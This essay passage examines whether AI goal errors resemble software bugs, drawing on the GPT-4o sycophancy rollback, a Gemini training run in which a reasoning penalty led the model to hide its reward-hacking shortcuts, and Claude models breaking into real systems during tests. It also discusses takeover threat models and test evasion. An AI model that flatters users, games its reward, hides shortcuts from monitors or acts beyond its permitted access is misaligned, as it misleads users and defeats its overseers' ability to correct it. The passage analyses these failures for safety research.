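On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The faulty version was therefore in use for up to five days in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

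OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and gives each a weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.7, while users' feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has 25 percent of the total weight, the honest answer wins by 0.875 to 0.75. If it has 50 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75. So if two changes each shifted 25 percent of the weight to feedback, the flattering answer would win only when both were made. Testing each change separately would miss this, just as testing the two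 parts of the landing system in *Moths to the Flame* separately would have missed their interaction.

OpenAI tested the combined update before release. The update did well on automated evaluations, but none of them measured flattery. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users. That trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, much the same information that had gone into the new reward, so it was unlikely to expose a mistake in the reward. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it.

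OpenAI had already written the correct requirement into its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to release a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". As with Mars Polar Lander, people in the organization knew the requirement, but it did not reach the part of the system that needed it.

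OpenAI had released about five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before it published its account of the incident, and it withdrew only this one. None of the other incident reports here comes as close to giving a failure rate, but five updates are far too few for a reliable estimate.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to this reasoning too. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

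A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in its solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that its reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

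If the signs in the solutions fairly measure the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its words alone would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run without the mistake, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning them in the faulty run. The faulty run was small and not part of any production model, and Google measured the effect by analyzing the run afterwards. But the error is worrying because it damaged one of the tools developers use to find other errors. Yudkowsky's early plans for correcting an AI had the same weakness, since they depended on a correction mechanism with no serious mistakes of its own.

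### Misalignment as an engineering bug

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". In 2026, a specialist in testing computer chips and self-driving cars argued more broadly that many cases of *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, are like ordinary bugs. The developers asked for the wrong thing, or their training examples did not distinguish what they wanted from something similar. Engineers can find either mistake by systematic testing and correct it.

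A medical AI trained on records in which doctors watch over the most serious cases might learn to be careful when a doctor is present instead of when the patient is very ill. Both rules fit the records equally well, so a higher training score would not reveal the mistake. But a tester who listed the two conditions separately would see that the records had no seriously ill patients without a doctor present, and could test that combination.

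The specialist does not count every bug as misalignment. If the medical AI misses a rare disease because it never saw an example, it lacks an ability but may have the right goal. The specialist also makes an exception for *strategic deception*, in which an AI recognizes that people are testing it and behaves well to keep a hidden goal. The specialist accepts that such deception may account for most of the danger, but expects that fixing ordinary bugs would make it easier to recognize, by leaving fewer innocent explanations for odd behavior.

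The incidents of 2019 and 2025 fit the argument well, but Google's is harder to classify. An ordinary mistake caused it, yet the resulting model hid more of what it did. The model need not have planned to deceive anyone, since training gave higher rewards to shortcuts that went undisclosed. Even so, a bug can apparently produce some of the same behavior as strategic deception, and developers who postpone studying deception until the bugs are fixed might miss the connection.

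In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Fixing the misconfiguration would have kept the models away from real systems but would not have changed either tendency.

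### How many errors go unnoticed

The people who made these mistakes were among the most skilled in the field, so inexperience is not a good explanation. They noticed the mistakes before anything irreversible happened and could retrain or withdraw the model, although that may not always be possible. This favors the weak form of the argument about AI goals. However, an error that nobody could repair would look very different from these, and three incidents with harmless or limited consequences are weak evidence of how common such an error would be.

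These cases also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many training runs had correct rewards. The count of errors is also incomplete. Developers noticed the explicit stories and constant flattery within days because both were obvious. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified only lowered scores, and companies across the industry used them for about 18 months before OpenAI published its audit. An objective with a subtle error could go unnoticed for at least as long.

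Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that after the break-ins, the company scanned about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three incidents. The scan had overlooked some records in which a model had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered only in August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. That search worked because Anthropic knew what to look for, and internet addresses are easy to find in a record. A mistaken goal leaves no such standard trace, so developers would have to suspect a particular mistake and then devise a test for it.

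## Whether an AI's goals are like a program

Software defect rates may be a poor guide to errors in an AI's goals, because developers now shape those goals mostly through training, whereas programmers write a program line by line and a computer carries it out literally. A trained system can learn people's wishes even when nobody could write them down, and small random errors in what it learns may do little harm. But a system that searches hard for a high score can turn a small error into a large one, which ordinary programs rarely do.

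### Written goals and learned goals

The comparison with code was more natural when people imagined programmers writing an AI's goals by hand. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and so needs a function that scores every possible world by the happiness in it. No programming language has a command for happiness, so the programmer would have to define it in terms a computer can process, and philosophers cannot agree on a definition even in ordinary words. Bostrom considered this approach hopeless for any rich human value. It was one of several he discussed, as the reading guide *Superintelligence 20* shows, and another was to select AIs with desirable values by a process like evolution.

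MIRI also expected an AI to learn its goals. In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI observed that people can't write a rule for recognizing cats in pictures but can build a system that learns to recognize them from examples.

When an AI learns its goal, defects can occur outside the code. OpenAI's summarizing model learned to copy because of a mistake in the instructions to its raters, which a count of defects per line of code would have missed. A learned goal can also go wrong through the choice of examples, the raters' judgments or the code that runs the training. Only that code resembles the software measured in the defect counts, and a small error in it can still do serious damage, as OpenAI's reversed sign showed in 2019.

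Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have made it much easier to state what people want. To illustrate the difficulty, Yudkowsky had imagined a genie that, asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, throws her out of it. Nate Soares of MIRI used the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. GPT-4, however, generally did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett concludes that developers will soon be able to ask a model how good an outcome is and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. Models have become far more capable since GPT-4, which strengthens his case.

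Barnett does not argue that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes, and the usual reply is that an AI may understand exactly what its makers intended and still pursue something else. Rob Bensinger made this point in the title of an essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". MIRI compared this to evolution in its agenda, noting that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

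Barnett agrees that understanding a goal is different from having it. But he points out that Bensinger's essay was about an AI that cares too much about a goal its programmers specified incorrectly. A model that helps people state the right goal would remove that part of the problem.

Stating the wrong goal corresponds to a requirements error in software, and failing to instill the right goal corresponds to an implementation error. The software record may well overstate the risk of the first kind, because the programmers in Jones's data could not ask their own program what the customer had probably meant. It probably understates the risk of the second. A sorting program with correct code will sort, but a trained system can do well in every test and still have learned a different goal, and developers cannot yet read its goal from the numbers inside it. GPT-4o flattered its users even though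 OpenAI had written down that it should not.

A judge that meets Barnett's standard of ordinary human judgment will still get some cases wrong, even if it is right about nearly every case people bring to it. Those errors matter more if another system is searching for them.

### Tolerance for small errors

One wrong character can stop a program from running or reverse what it does. Small errors usually do less harm to a trained network. For example, a language model loses little of its ability when researchers swap two of its neighboring layers. This shows that the network's abilities survive damage, but a network with the wrong goal could be just as robust.

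Training also tolerates some errors in its data. Suppose each rater has a 20 percent chance of preferring the worse of two answers, and raters err independently. A majority of five raters will be wrong about 6 percent of the time, and a majority of 25 about once in 2,700 cases. As with programs that vote, adding raters does not correct mistakes they share. If all the raters prefer flattery, more of them will make the model more certain to flatter. But a programmer's random typing errors are not outvoted the way raters' random errors are, so software defect rates overstate the risk of random mistakes in a learned goal.

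In their essay "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose make a broader case and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Steven Byrnes quotes several of their reasons in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Most children become reasonably decent adults, even though parents can influence their brains only from outside, with crude tools such as rewards and punishments. Developers have more control over an AI because they can inspect and adjust every number in it. Pope and Belrose also expect training to break up any secret plan, because the parts of the network that sustain the plan could be doing something more useful. Developers can also run the same experiment many times, resetting the AI's memory after each run.

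Byrnes replies that these arguments assume future AI will be trained much like today's language models. He expects the most powerful systems to keep learning as they work, as brains do. Each experiment would then change the system, so nobody could repeat it exactly. People can also hold a secret desire for years, even though their brains keep learning. He thinks the comparison with children gives parents too much credit, since evolution supplied the social drives that make upbringing work, and nobody knows how to write those drives down. Defenders of the optimistic case answer that their arguments apply to any system whose developers directly adjust its internal numbers.

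*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* raises a different objection, that an AI may predict very well what people want and still come to care about something else as its abilities and circumstances change. This objection applies to language models too.

AI developers have an advantage over parents because they can inspect every number in a network, but programmers have the same access to their code and understand it far better. Byrnes notes that the people who maintain an ordinary program can usually explain odd behavior quickly, often in minutes. Explaining why a language model wrote "apple" and not "banana" might take decades. Jones's removal rates depend on people finding the cause of a problem, so in this respect they may be too optimistic for AI.

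Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that a trained AI's values will differ somewhat from its makers' and asks whether the difference would matter. People's values also differ, and one person might reach different values depending on how a period of reflection went. Putting an AI with values in that range in charge would be no worse, on average, than putting another person in charge. This challenges the strong form of the argument about AI goals. Grace says nobody knows how close an AI's values must be to human values for the difference not to matter.

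Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. He thought an AI with every human value except the dislike of boredom might create a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that people may leave out a whole value when they write values down from memory, as a child drawing a face may forget the nose, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never produce a face without a nose. She expects errors in learned values to be similarly small and says she cannot describe a slight difference that would be catastrophic.

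The example is good evidence about learning, but a face generator imitates typical faces. A system that searched for the image a face detector scores highest would exploit the detector's mistakes, and the resulting image might not look like a face at all. Grace also makes an exception for the possibility that training accidentally produces an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values. Its real values could then be almost anything.

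### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, an AI pursuing a goal that omits even one thing people value eventually makes them worse off, with no limit on how much worse. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The AI's goal includes only some of these attributes.

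A made-up example with two attributes shows how this works. An AI runs a delivery service, and people value its speed *s* and its safety *t* equally, so the true value of an outcome is *s* + *t*. Reaching a speed of *s* uses 2^*s* units of resources, and a safety level of *t* uses 2^*t*, so each extra point costs twice as much as the one before. The service has 32 units in total. The AI's goal is speed alone, and it takes resources from safety to increase it:

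| Speed | Safety | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 4.58 | 7.58 |
| 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 4.58 | 3.00 | 7.58 |
| 4.95 | 0.00 | 4.95 |
| just under 5 | −10.00 | about −5 |

The incomplete goal helps at first because the service starts out too slow. After the second row, each gain in speed is worth less than what the AI gives up for it. Between the last two rows, the AI gives up ten points of safety for less than 0.05 points of speed. Speed can approach 5 but never reach it, so the AI can always gain a little more, and the true value keeps falling.

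The theorem has two main conditions. The first is that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for any level of value, the set of achievable outcomes at least that good must be *compact*, which here means that no attribute can go to infinity within it.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to leave people worse off than at the start. If something kept safety from dropping below 3, the AI would stop at the third row, and people would be as well off as when it began. When both conditions hold, the result does not depend on which incomplete goal the developers choose or how the AI pursues it.

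The model also assumes that the AI ignores the omitted attribute completely, and that assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the delivery AI does value safety, but gives it the wrong weight compared with speed:

| Weight on safety (correct weight: 1) | True value the AI reaches |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.996 |
| 0.5 | 7.83 |
| 0.01 | 3.33 |
| 0 | falls without limit |

A 10 percent error in the weight loses almost no value, because near the best compromise a small shift gains about as much in speed as it loses in safety. Using half the correct weight loses only about 2 percent of the value. So the theorem supports Yudkowsky about missing values, while the same model supports Grace about slightly wrong ones. The numbers depend on the costs in the example, though, and not every small error in a goal is an error in a weight.

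Developers can also change the goal while the AI is working. In the first table, speed alone is a good goal until the second row, and someone who stopped the AI there would get the best possible result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that regularly updating the goal can guarantee improvement if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. They also showed that if the AI leaves every unmentioned attribute as it was, any progress on its stated goal is real progress. They admit that this is hard to do when the list of things to leave alone is long and unknown.

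An AI that gains by sacrificing a value omitted from its goal will look for ways to do so, which raises the chance that the omission causes a failure. Ordinary software has no such tendency. The missing requirement on Mars Polar Lander mattered because the legs happened to send a false signal, and nothing in the program was trying to produce one. Software defect rates therefore understate the risk of failure from a fixed goal that a strong optimizer pursues to the end.

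### Goals that are wrong about rare cases

A learned goal may cover everything people value and still be wrong about situations that were rare in its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2025) examines when a low average error in a learned reward guarantees good behavior from a system trained on it. The paper measures behavior by *regret*, how far the system falls short of the best possible result, on a scale from 0 to 1.

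One of their examples is a chatbot asked for help building a bomb. Suppose a refusal is worth 1 point and a harmful answer 0. One very odd way to write a harmful answer is to replace every space with a cat emoji. Say that answers in this style make up 1 in 100,000 of the training data, and that the learned reward is perfect except that it gives these answers 1.1 points.

1. The average error is 1.1 × 1/100,000, or 0.000011, so the reward looks almost flawless on any test drawn from the same data.
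2. The highest-scoring answer is now the harmful one in the odd style.
3. A chatbot that maximizes the learned reward gives that answer every time, so its regret is 1, the worst possible.

To rule this out, developers would have to get the average error below 1 in 100,000. Fluri and colleagues proved that a small enough error is always safe if the data include every possible case, but the error has to be smaller when the rarest case is rarer. They also proved that no fixed error guarantees safety if some bad behavior is rare enough in the data.

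Collecting different data may not help. If there are 10,000 distinct styles of harmful answer, at least one makes up no more than 1 in 10,000 examples in any data set. If developers accept an average error slightly above 1 in 10,000, no data set can give them a guarantee.

Developers often penalize a chatbot for straying from the way it originally wrote, as OpenAI did in its 2019 experiment. This makes the problem harder to trigger but does not remove it. Suppose the original chatbot almost always refused and used the odd, harmful style once in 100,000 answers. With the formula from that experiment and a penalty strength of 0.5, mistakenly giving that style a score of 7 would make it more common than refusal, even though the average error would be only 0.00007. Fluri and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for training on human preferences.

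These worst-case results show that a reward can have a low average error and still have a disastrous flaw, but they don't show how likely training is to produce such a reward. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They also suggest that such flaws may explain why people keep finding unusual prompts that make chatbots misbehave.

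The theorem, like Yampolskiy's claim that one bug negates a guarantee, is about what developers can be sure of. But a system that searches for the highest score may find the one case in 100,000 immediately, so a record based on ordinary use overstates reliability by an amount nobody has measured.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

A compiler translates what the programmer wrote, including the mistakes. An AI could instead treat its stated goal as a clue to what its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this. The method assumes that designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind and that it probably leads to good behavior there, but makes no assumption about how well it works in other situations.

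The method gives each possible true reward a probability. If a certain reward were the true one, the chance that the designer would have written the stated reward is taken to be proportional to

exp(β*V*),

where *V* is how well the stated reward's behavior in the training situations scores under the true reward, and β is how competent the AI takes the designer to be. The AI then applies Bayes' rule, combining these chances with its prior beliefs about what designers want.

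In the main example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and tests it on dirt and grass, never thinking of lava. Suppose the robot later has to choose between a route of four squares, two of them lava, and a route of eight safe squares, and it loses 1 point for every square it crosses. The stated reward adds no bonus or penalty for lava, but a true reward that valued lava at −5 or +5 would have led to the same behavior in training, so the robot cannot tell which value reflects what the designer wants.

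| True value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +5 | +6 | −8 |

A robot that follows the stated reward literally takes the short route through the lava. A robot that averages the three possibilities does the same, since the short route averages −4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the long route, which has the better worst case. In simulations, robots using this method went into lava much less often than literal ones, even when the designer had given them no way to label lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on first sorting each square into a known type of terrain. The literal robot could mistake lava for the target, and the other had more difficulty identifying which parts of the reward might be wrong.

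Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, for the same reason that it avoids lava. They suggest that it should ask the designer in such cases. The method also fails if the true reward is not among the possibilities the AI considers, and it treats designers' mistakes as independent, although real designers may share a bias. The researchers supplied the stated rewards themselves, so the simulations did not test real designers' mistakes.

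The assumption that the stated reward works in training is also doubtful. In the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, more than half of the final rewards failed on the task they were written for. An AI that trusted such a designer could see that the reward favors staying by the water and conclude that the designer wanted it to stay there. A lower β would make it less sure of this, but someone has to choose β. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the designer as knowing the true reward implicitly, which would not hold if people were mistaken about the goal itself.

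Where the method's assumptions hold, software defect rates overstate the risk of failure, because an omission in the stated goal no longer directly causes one. The method relies instead on the part of the system that interprets the goal, which programmers still have to get right.

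## Whether there is only one try

Developers will have made many attempts at giving AI systems good goals before any system can do irreversible harm. Their odds of success with the first such system depend on how many rounds of repair come before it and whether the dangerous errors show up while people can still correct them. In a simple model, ten rounds raise the odds from nearly hopeless to good if testing can reveal every error, but if one error in ten stays hidden, the odds stay below 50% however many rounds there are.

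### Yudkowsky's claim

The best-known statement of the no-repair premise is Yudkowsky's 2022 MIRI essay, *AGI Ruin*. He writes that alignment, meaning getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, has to work on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure at that level would kill everyone. He accepts that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems before then, and he thinks that with unlimited retries they would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

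He would accept a powerful AI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His argument therefore requires only that at least one fatal defect survive until the critical try, whereas the strong form requires every defect to be fatal. He expects current methods to make the survival of such a defect nearly certain.

Yudkowsky's main reason is that good behavior has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones. Developers cannot let a lethal AI misbehave and then correct it, so they have to train it while it is too weak to do much damage. Some problems may not exist at that stage. For example, an AI might start faking good behavior only once it is capable enough to deceive its makers. If this problem appears at a typical point, he guesses, about half of the others will appear even later. Developers could try to produce such problems early in the laboratory,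 but they would have to predict all of them, reproduce them, and find solutions that still worked on the real system.

He also argues that nobody can prepare indefinitely, because he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can.

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that the critical try has to succeed, but says Yudkowsky often shifts from that claim to another, that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot, even about deception. He also sees no reason to expect one big leap from safe to dangerous conditions, because developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually grows.

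Christiano's own worry is that failures may not force the institutions building AI to solve alignment until it is too late. A company whose rockets explode has to fix them before it can sell launches, but an AI company can probably build valuable products without solving alignment.

### What makes a try critical

A 2024 analysis opens with the example of drinking from a bottle of water. The first sip is in a sense a critical try, because someone who drinks poison doesn't get to learn from it, but nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. We can't infer how likely a failure is from the fact that it would be final, so the no-repair premise is alarming only if there is some other reason to expect a failure.

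For AI, the analysis places the critical try at the first moment when AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. Until then, people are safe because AIs lack the power to do it. From then on, people are safe only if AIs choose not to. There are four ways to reach that point:

| What AIs would be able to do | Prospects of preventing it |
|---|---|
| One AI could take over alone | Plausible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist any single AI |
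| Several AIs could take over by working together | Harder, because the AIs that people use to restrain one another could conspire |
| Several AIs could take over by each seeking power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because keeping AIs from communicating would not stop it |
| The same, over a long period | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

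An uncoordinated takeover might follow a war or natural disaster that weakened everyone's defenses at once. One AI's attempt might also prompt others to make their own.

If people could prevent all four situations, there would be no critical try of this kind, and the argument from software defects would lose its fourth premise. The analysis recommends making sure that no AI could ever take over alone. It offers less hope of preventing the other situations if AI development continues unabated, because people may need powerful AIs to keep other powerful AIs in check.

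In those other cases, a catastrophe would require several AIs to have faulty goals at about the same time, which would be very unlikely if their errors were independent. But copies of one model share its goals, and Ron and colleagues found that models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

The critical try may also be hard to recognize. Each new AI might have a somewhat better chance of taking over than the last, with no clear threshold. If one critical try succeeded, more would follow with stronger systems. One reader of the analysis objected that people could lose control before any AI was able to seize it, for instance if AI made research ten times faster and nobody could steer the result.

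The analysis cites the Moon landing as proof that people sometimes get a complicated thing right the first time, because rehearsals with less at stake had taught them enough. The main disagreement is over whether AI allows such rehearsals. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI has to reject catastrophic options when it gets them, but nobody can safely test whether it will by giving it a real one.

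An AI's goals need not be perfect. According to Carlsmith's later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, its motives have to produce safe behavior in the dangerous situations it actually meets. An error in its goals that never leads to unsafe behavior in those situations would not count as a critical defect, just as the potentially fatal errors on the Shuttle's first flight did no harm.

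### Rehearsals before the critical try

In the 2015 discussion in *Learning to get things right first time*, commenter Jacob Cannell proposed simulation as the general answer to one-shot problems. A good enough simulation might amount to "creating the Matrix", but he thought this might be no more complex than building the AI. He also argued for testing at smaller scale. Because a human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, he expected that whatever produces empathy and altruism could be tested in AI near human level before anyone built something much smarter.

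Cannell conceded that releasing a superintelligence into the world has to go right the first time, but denied that developers have to get its morality right on their first attempt at designing it. That distinction is sensible, but it relies heavily on the simulation. A missile defense system behaves the same way in a simulation as in a war, but an AI that can tell the difference might not. Recent models show signs of getting better at detecting when they are being tested, according to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which makes tests less informative.

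Other critics reject the phrase "first try" altogether. Fairly general AI systems already exist, and the early ones were far too weak to disempower humanity. If a later system can do so, it will come after many attempts to align its predecessors, so "last try" would be a better description of the attempt to align it. Earlier AIs would also have helped to build it.

This is right, but even many tries may not expose the errors that matter. The Shuttle's software still had hundreds of undiscovered errors after years of testing and flights.

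Sam Bowman of Anthropic turned the case for iteration into a plan in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). The name comes from the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough, soon enough, to predict whether a given attempt will work. He proposes to catch the failures:

1. Train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless with existing methods.
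2. Examine it in several largely independent ways, such as studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behavior.
3. If there is a warning sign, find its approximate cause.
4. Go back to a point in training before the problem and try again with a change.
5. Repeat until the warning signs stop, then release the model and keep monitoring it.

Anthropic had already done something similar on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found reward hacking on coding tasks, and partly corrected it by changing the training.

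Bowman thinks no single test would be reliable, but that about half a dozen together could catch dangerous misalignment in systems roughly as capable as human experts. He does not expect this to last, because much more capable systems might get past the tests in ways no person had thought of, and existing training methods might stop working on them. He hopes that by then trustworthy AIs roughly as capable as human experts will be doing much of the safety research.

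He also warns that repeating the loop can make the tests less reliable. If developers keep changing a model until no test flags a problem, they may select a model that evades the tests. He thinks thousands of rounds might do little damage if the tests are excellent and varied, but a handful could be too many if there are only two or three tests.

Some made-up numbers show why a long series of failed rounds is a bad sign even when the tests don't wear out. Suppose a share *p* of training attempts produce a dangerous model, and the tests miss a dangerous model with probability *m* but never reject a safe one. The chance that a model is dangerous after it has passed is

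*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

If half of all attempts are dangerous and the tests miss 1 percent of them, developers will need about two attempts to get a model that passes, and it will have a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If 99 percent of attempts are dangerous and the tests are equally good, they will need about 50 attempts, and the model that finally passes will be about as likely to be dangerous as safe. Developers who have failed 49 times should suspect that nearly all of their attempts are dangerous.

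### Problems that repair does not reach

Bowman's plan depends on people being able to see that something is wrong. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that repair is most likely to fail at this step. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks that if this works for AI, people will probably survive without special effort, and that researchers should therefore concentrate on the cases where it doesn't.

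One of Wentworth's examples is a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some errors but stop the software from reporting others. The dashboard looks better even though the product has become worse, and nobody can repair the errors that are no longer reported. Wentworth believes that training an AI on people's ratings has the same effect, because it rewards errors that raters overlook as much as it rewards good answers. This can happen even if the AI is not clever or deceptive. Google's faulty training run, which taught a model to hide more of its shortcuts, is fairly close to what he describes.

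People can also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for home use. The generator works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb. His historical case is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test would not have exposed the harm, which became clear only after decades of widespread use. Both products did what people had asked for, so these are requirements errors.

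Several readers thought Wentworth's distinction was too sharp. One pointed out that training on ratings fixes some problems and hides others, so it could still raise the chance of success. Wentworth answered that companies will fix the visible problems anyway for commercial reasons, and he put the chance that iteration fails for very advanced AI close to 1. His examples show that hidden problems are common, but they don't support a figure that high. People eventually discovered what lead was doing, for example, and could stop using it.

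A later reply, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), asks whether developers could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and move carefully toward one that always does. Its author still thinks trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, is more positive about the present. He thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned, and he expects developers to cope if all the problems are easy to detect. So far, misbehaving models have mostly been easy to catch, for instance because they wrote down their bad reasoning.

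He remains very worried because he thinks developers have not yet met the hard problems. Developers have a right answer to work toward while people can read a record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, but they lose it once the model's actions are too complex for people to judge. He is most concerned about training AIs on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because these tasks reward gathering money and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20 to 25 percent. By late 2025 developers had done little training of that kind.

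If nobody can check the result, developers will need a training process they trust in advance, which Hubinger calls "one-shotting alignment". The methods he proposes for developing one are forms of rehearsal. Researchers can deliberately build models with known faults and practice finding and correcting those faults. They can also look inside a model for signs of bad intentions, since a more capable model may be better at behaving well under observation without being better at hiding its thoughts.

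### How the number of repairs changes the odds

A comment on Wentworth's essay states the issue more precisely than "one try" does: repair may eventually find a solution if one exists, but it isn't guaranteed to do so within a particular number of rounds. If AI becomes dangerous very suddenly, people get no rounds of repair. If it becomes dangerous gradually, they get some but may still run out.

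The software data give a rough idea of how much each round is worth. Suppose a system starts with ten critical defects on average. In every round, developers find 40 percent of those that remain, about what Jones assumes for one stage of testing, and 7 percent of their repairs introduce a new critical defect. Each round then leaves

1 − 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.07 = 0.628

of the defects. After *n* rounds the average number is 10 × 0.628^*n*, and the chance that none remain is *e* raised to minus that number, as in the simplest model for software. Defects that testing cannot reveal stay in the total however many rounds there are.

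| Rounds of repair | All defects can show up | One in ten stays hidden | Half stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 3 | 8% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 38% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 91% | 34% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 37% | 0.7% |

The starting number of ten defects is arbitrary, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. The first row, with no repairs, is the base rate people have in mind when they say complex software never works the first time. The second column is close to the optimists' view, and the last column uses Yudkowsky's guess that about half of the problems appear late.

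Repairs that hide problems, which Wentworth worries about, would have much the same effect. If all the defects are visible at first, but one repair in ten hides a defect instead of removing it, about one hidden defect will remain at the end. The chance of success then never rises above about 34 percent, even after the tests reveal no more defects.

Rounds of repair on an earlier model may also help less with a later one because, according to the same comment, the problem keeps changing as AIs become more capable. Suppose each new model adds two critical defects to those left from the previous one, and tests can reveal all of them. The chance that a finished model has no critical defects then settles at about 3 percent with one round of repair per model, 52 percent with three, and 98 percent with ten. Developers might complete dozens of rounds in total in any of these cases, so the number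 of rounds per model matters more than the total.

The post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes the bad case. Inventors had been improving steam pumps for decades when Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. He gave it no brakes, since no earlier steam device had needed them, and he is said to have crashed it into a wall. In the post's AI scenario, developers successfully correct one AI and then build a far stronger one. Their methods fail on it because of problems they could have fixed with a little tinkering, but it escapes before they can. In the statistical model above, two new defects and no repairs would leave at most a 14 percent chance of success, even if the previous AI had been flawless.

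Commenters replied that the next AI will probably resemble the last one more than a vehicle resembles a pump, and that developers will train many smaller versions first. One also noted that a new catastrophic problem might appear at any step without being likely at every step. This is a fair criticism of the title's claim that people will likely die even if alignment is that easy. The post itself gives only a 10 percent chance of extinction from misaligned AI if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

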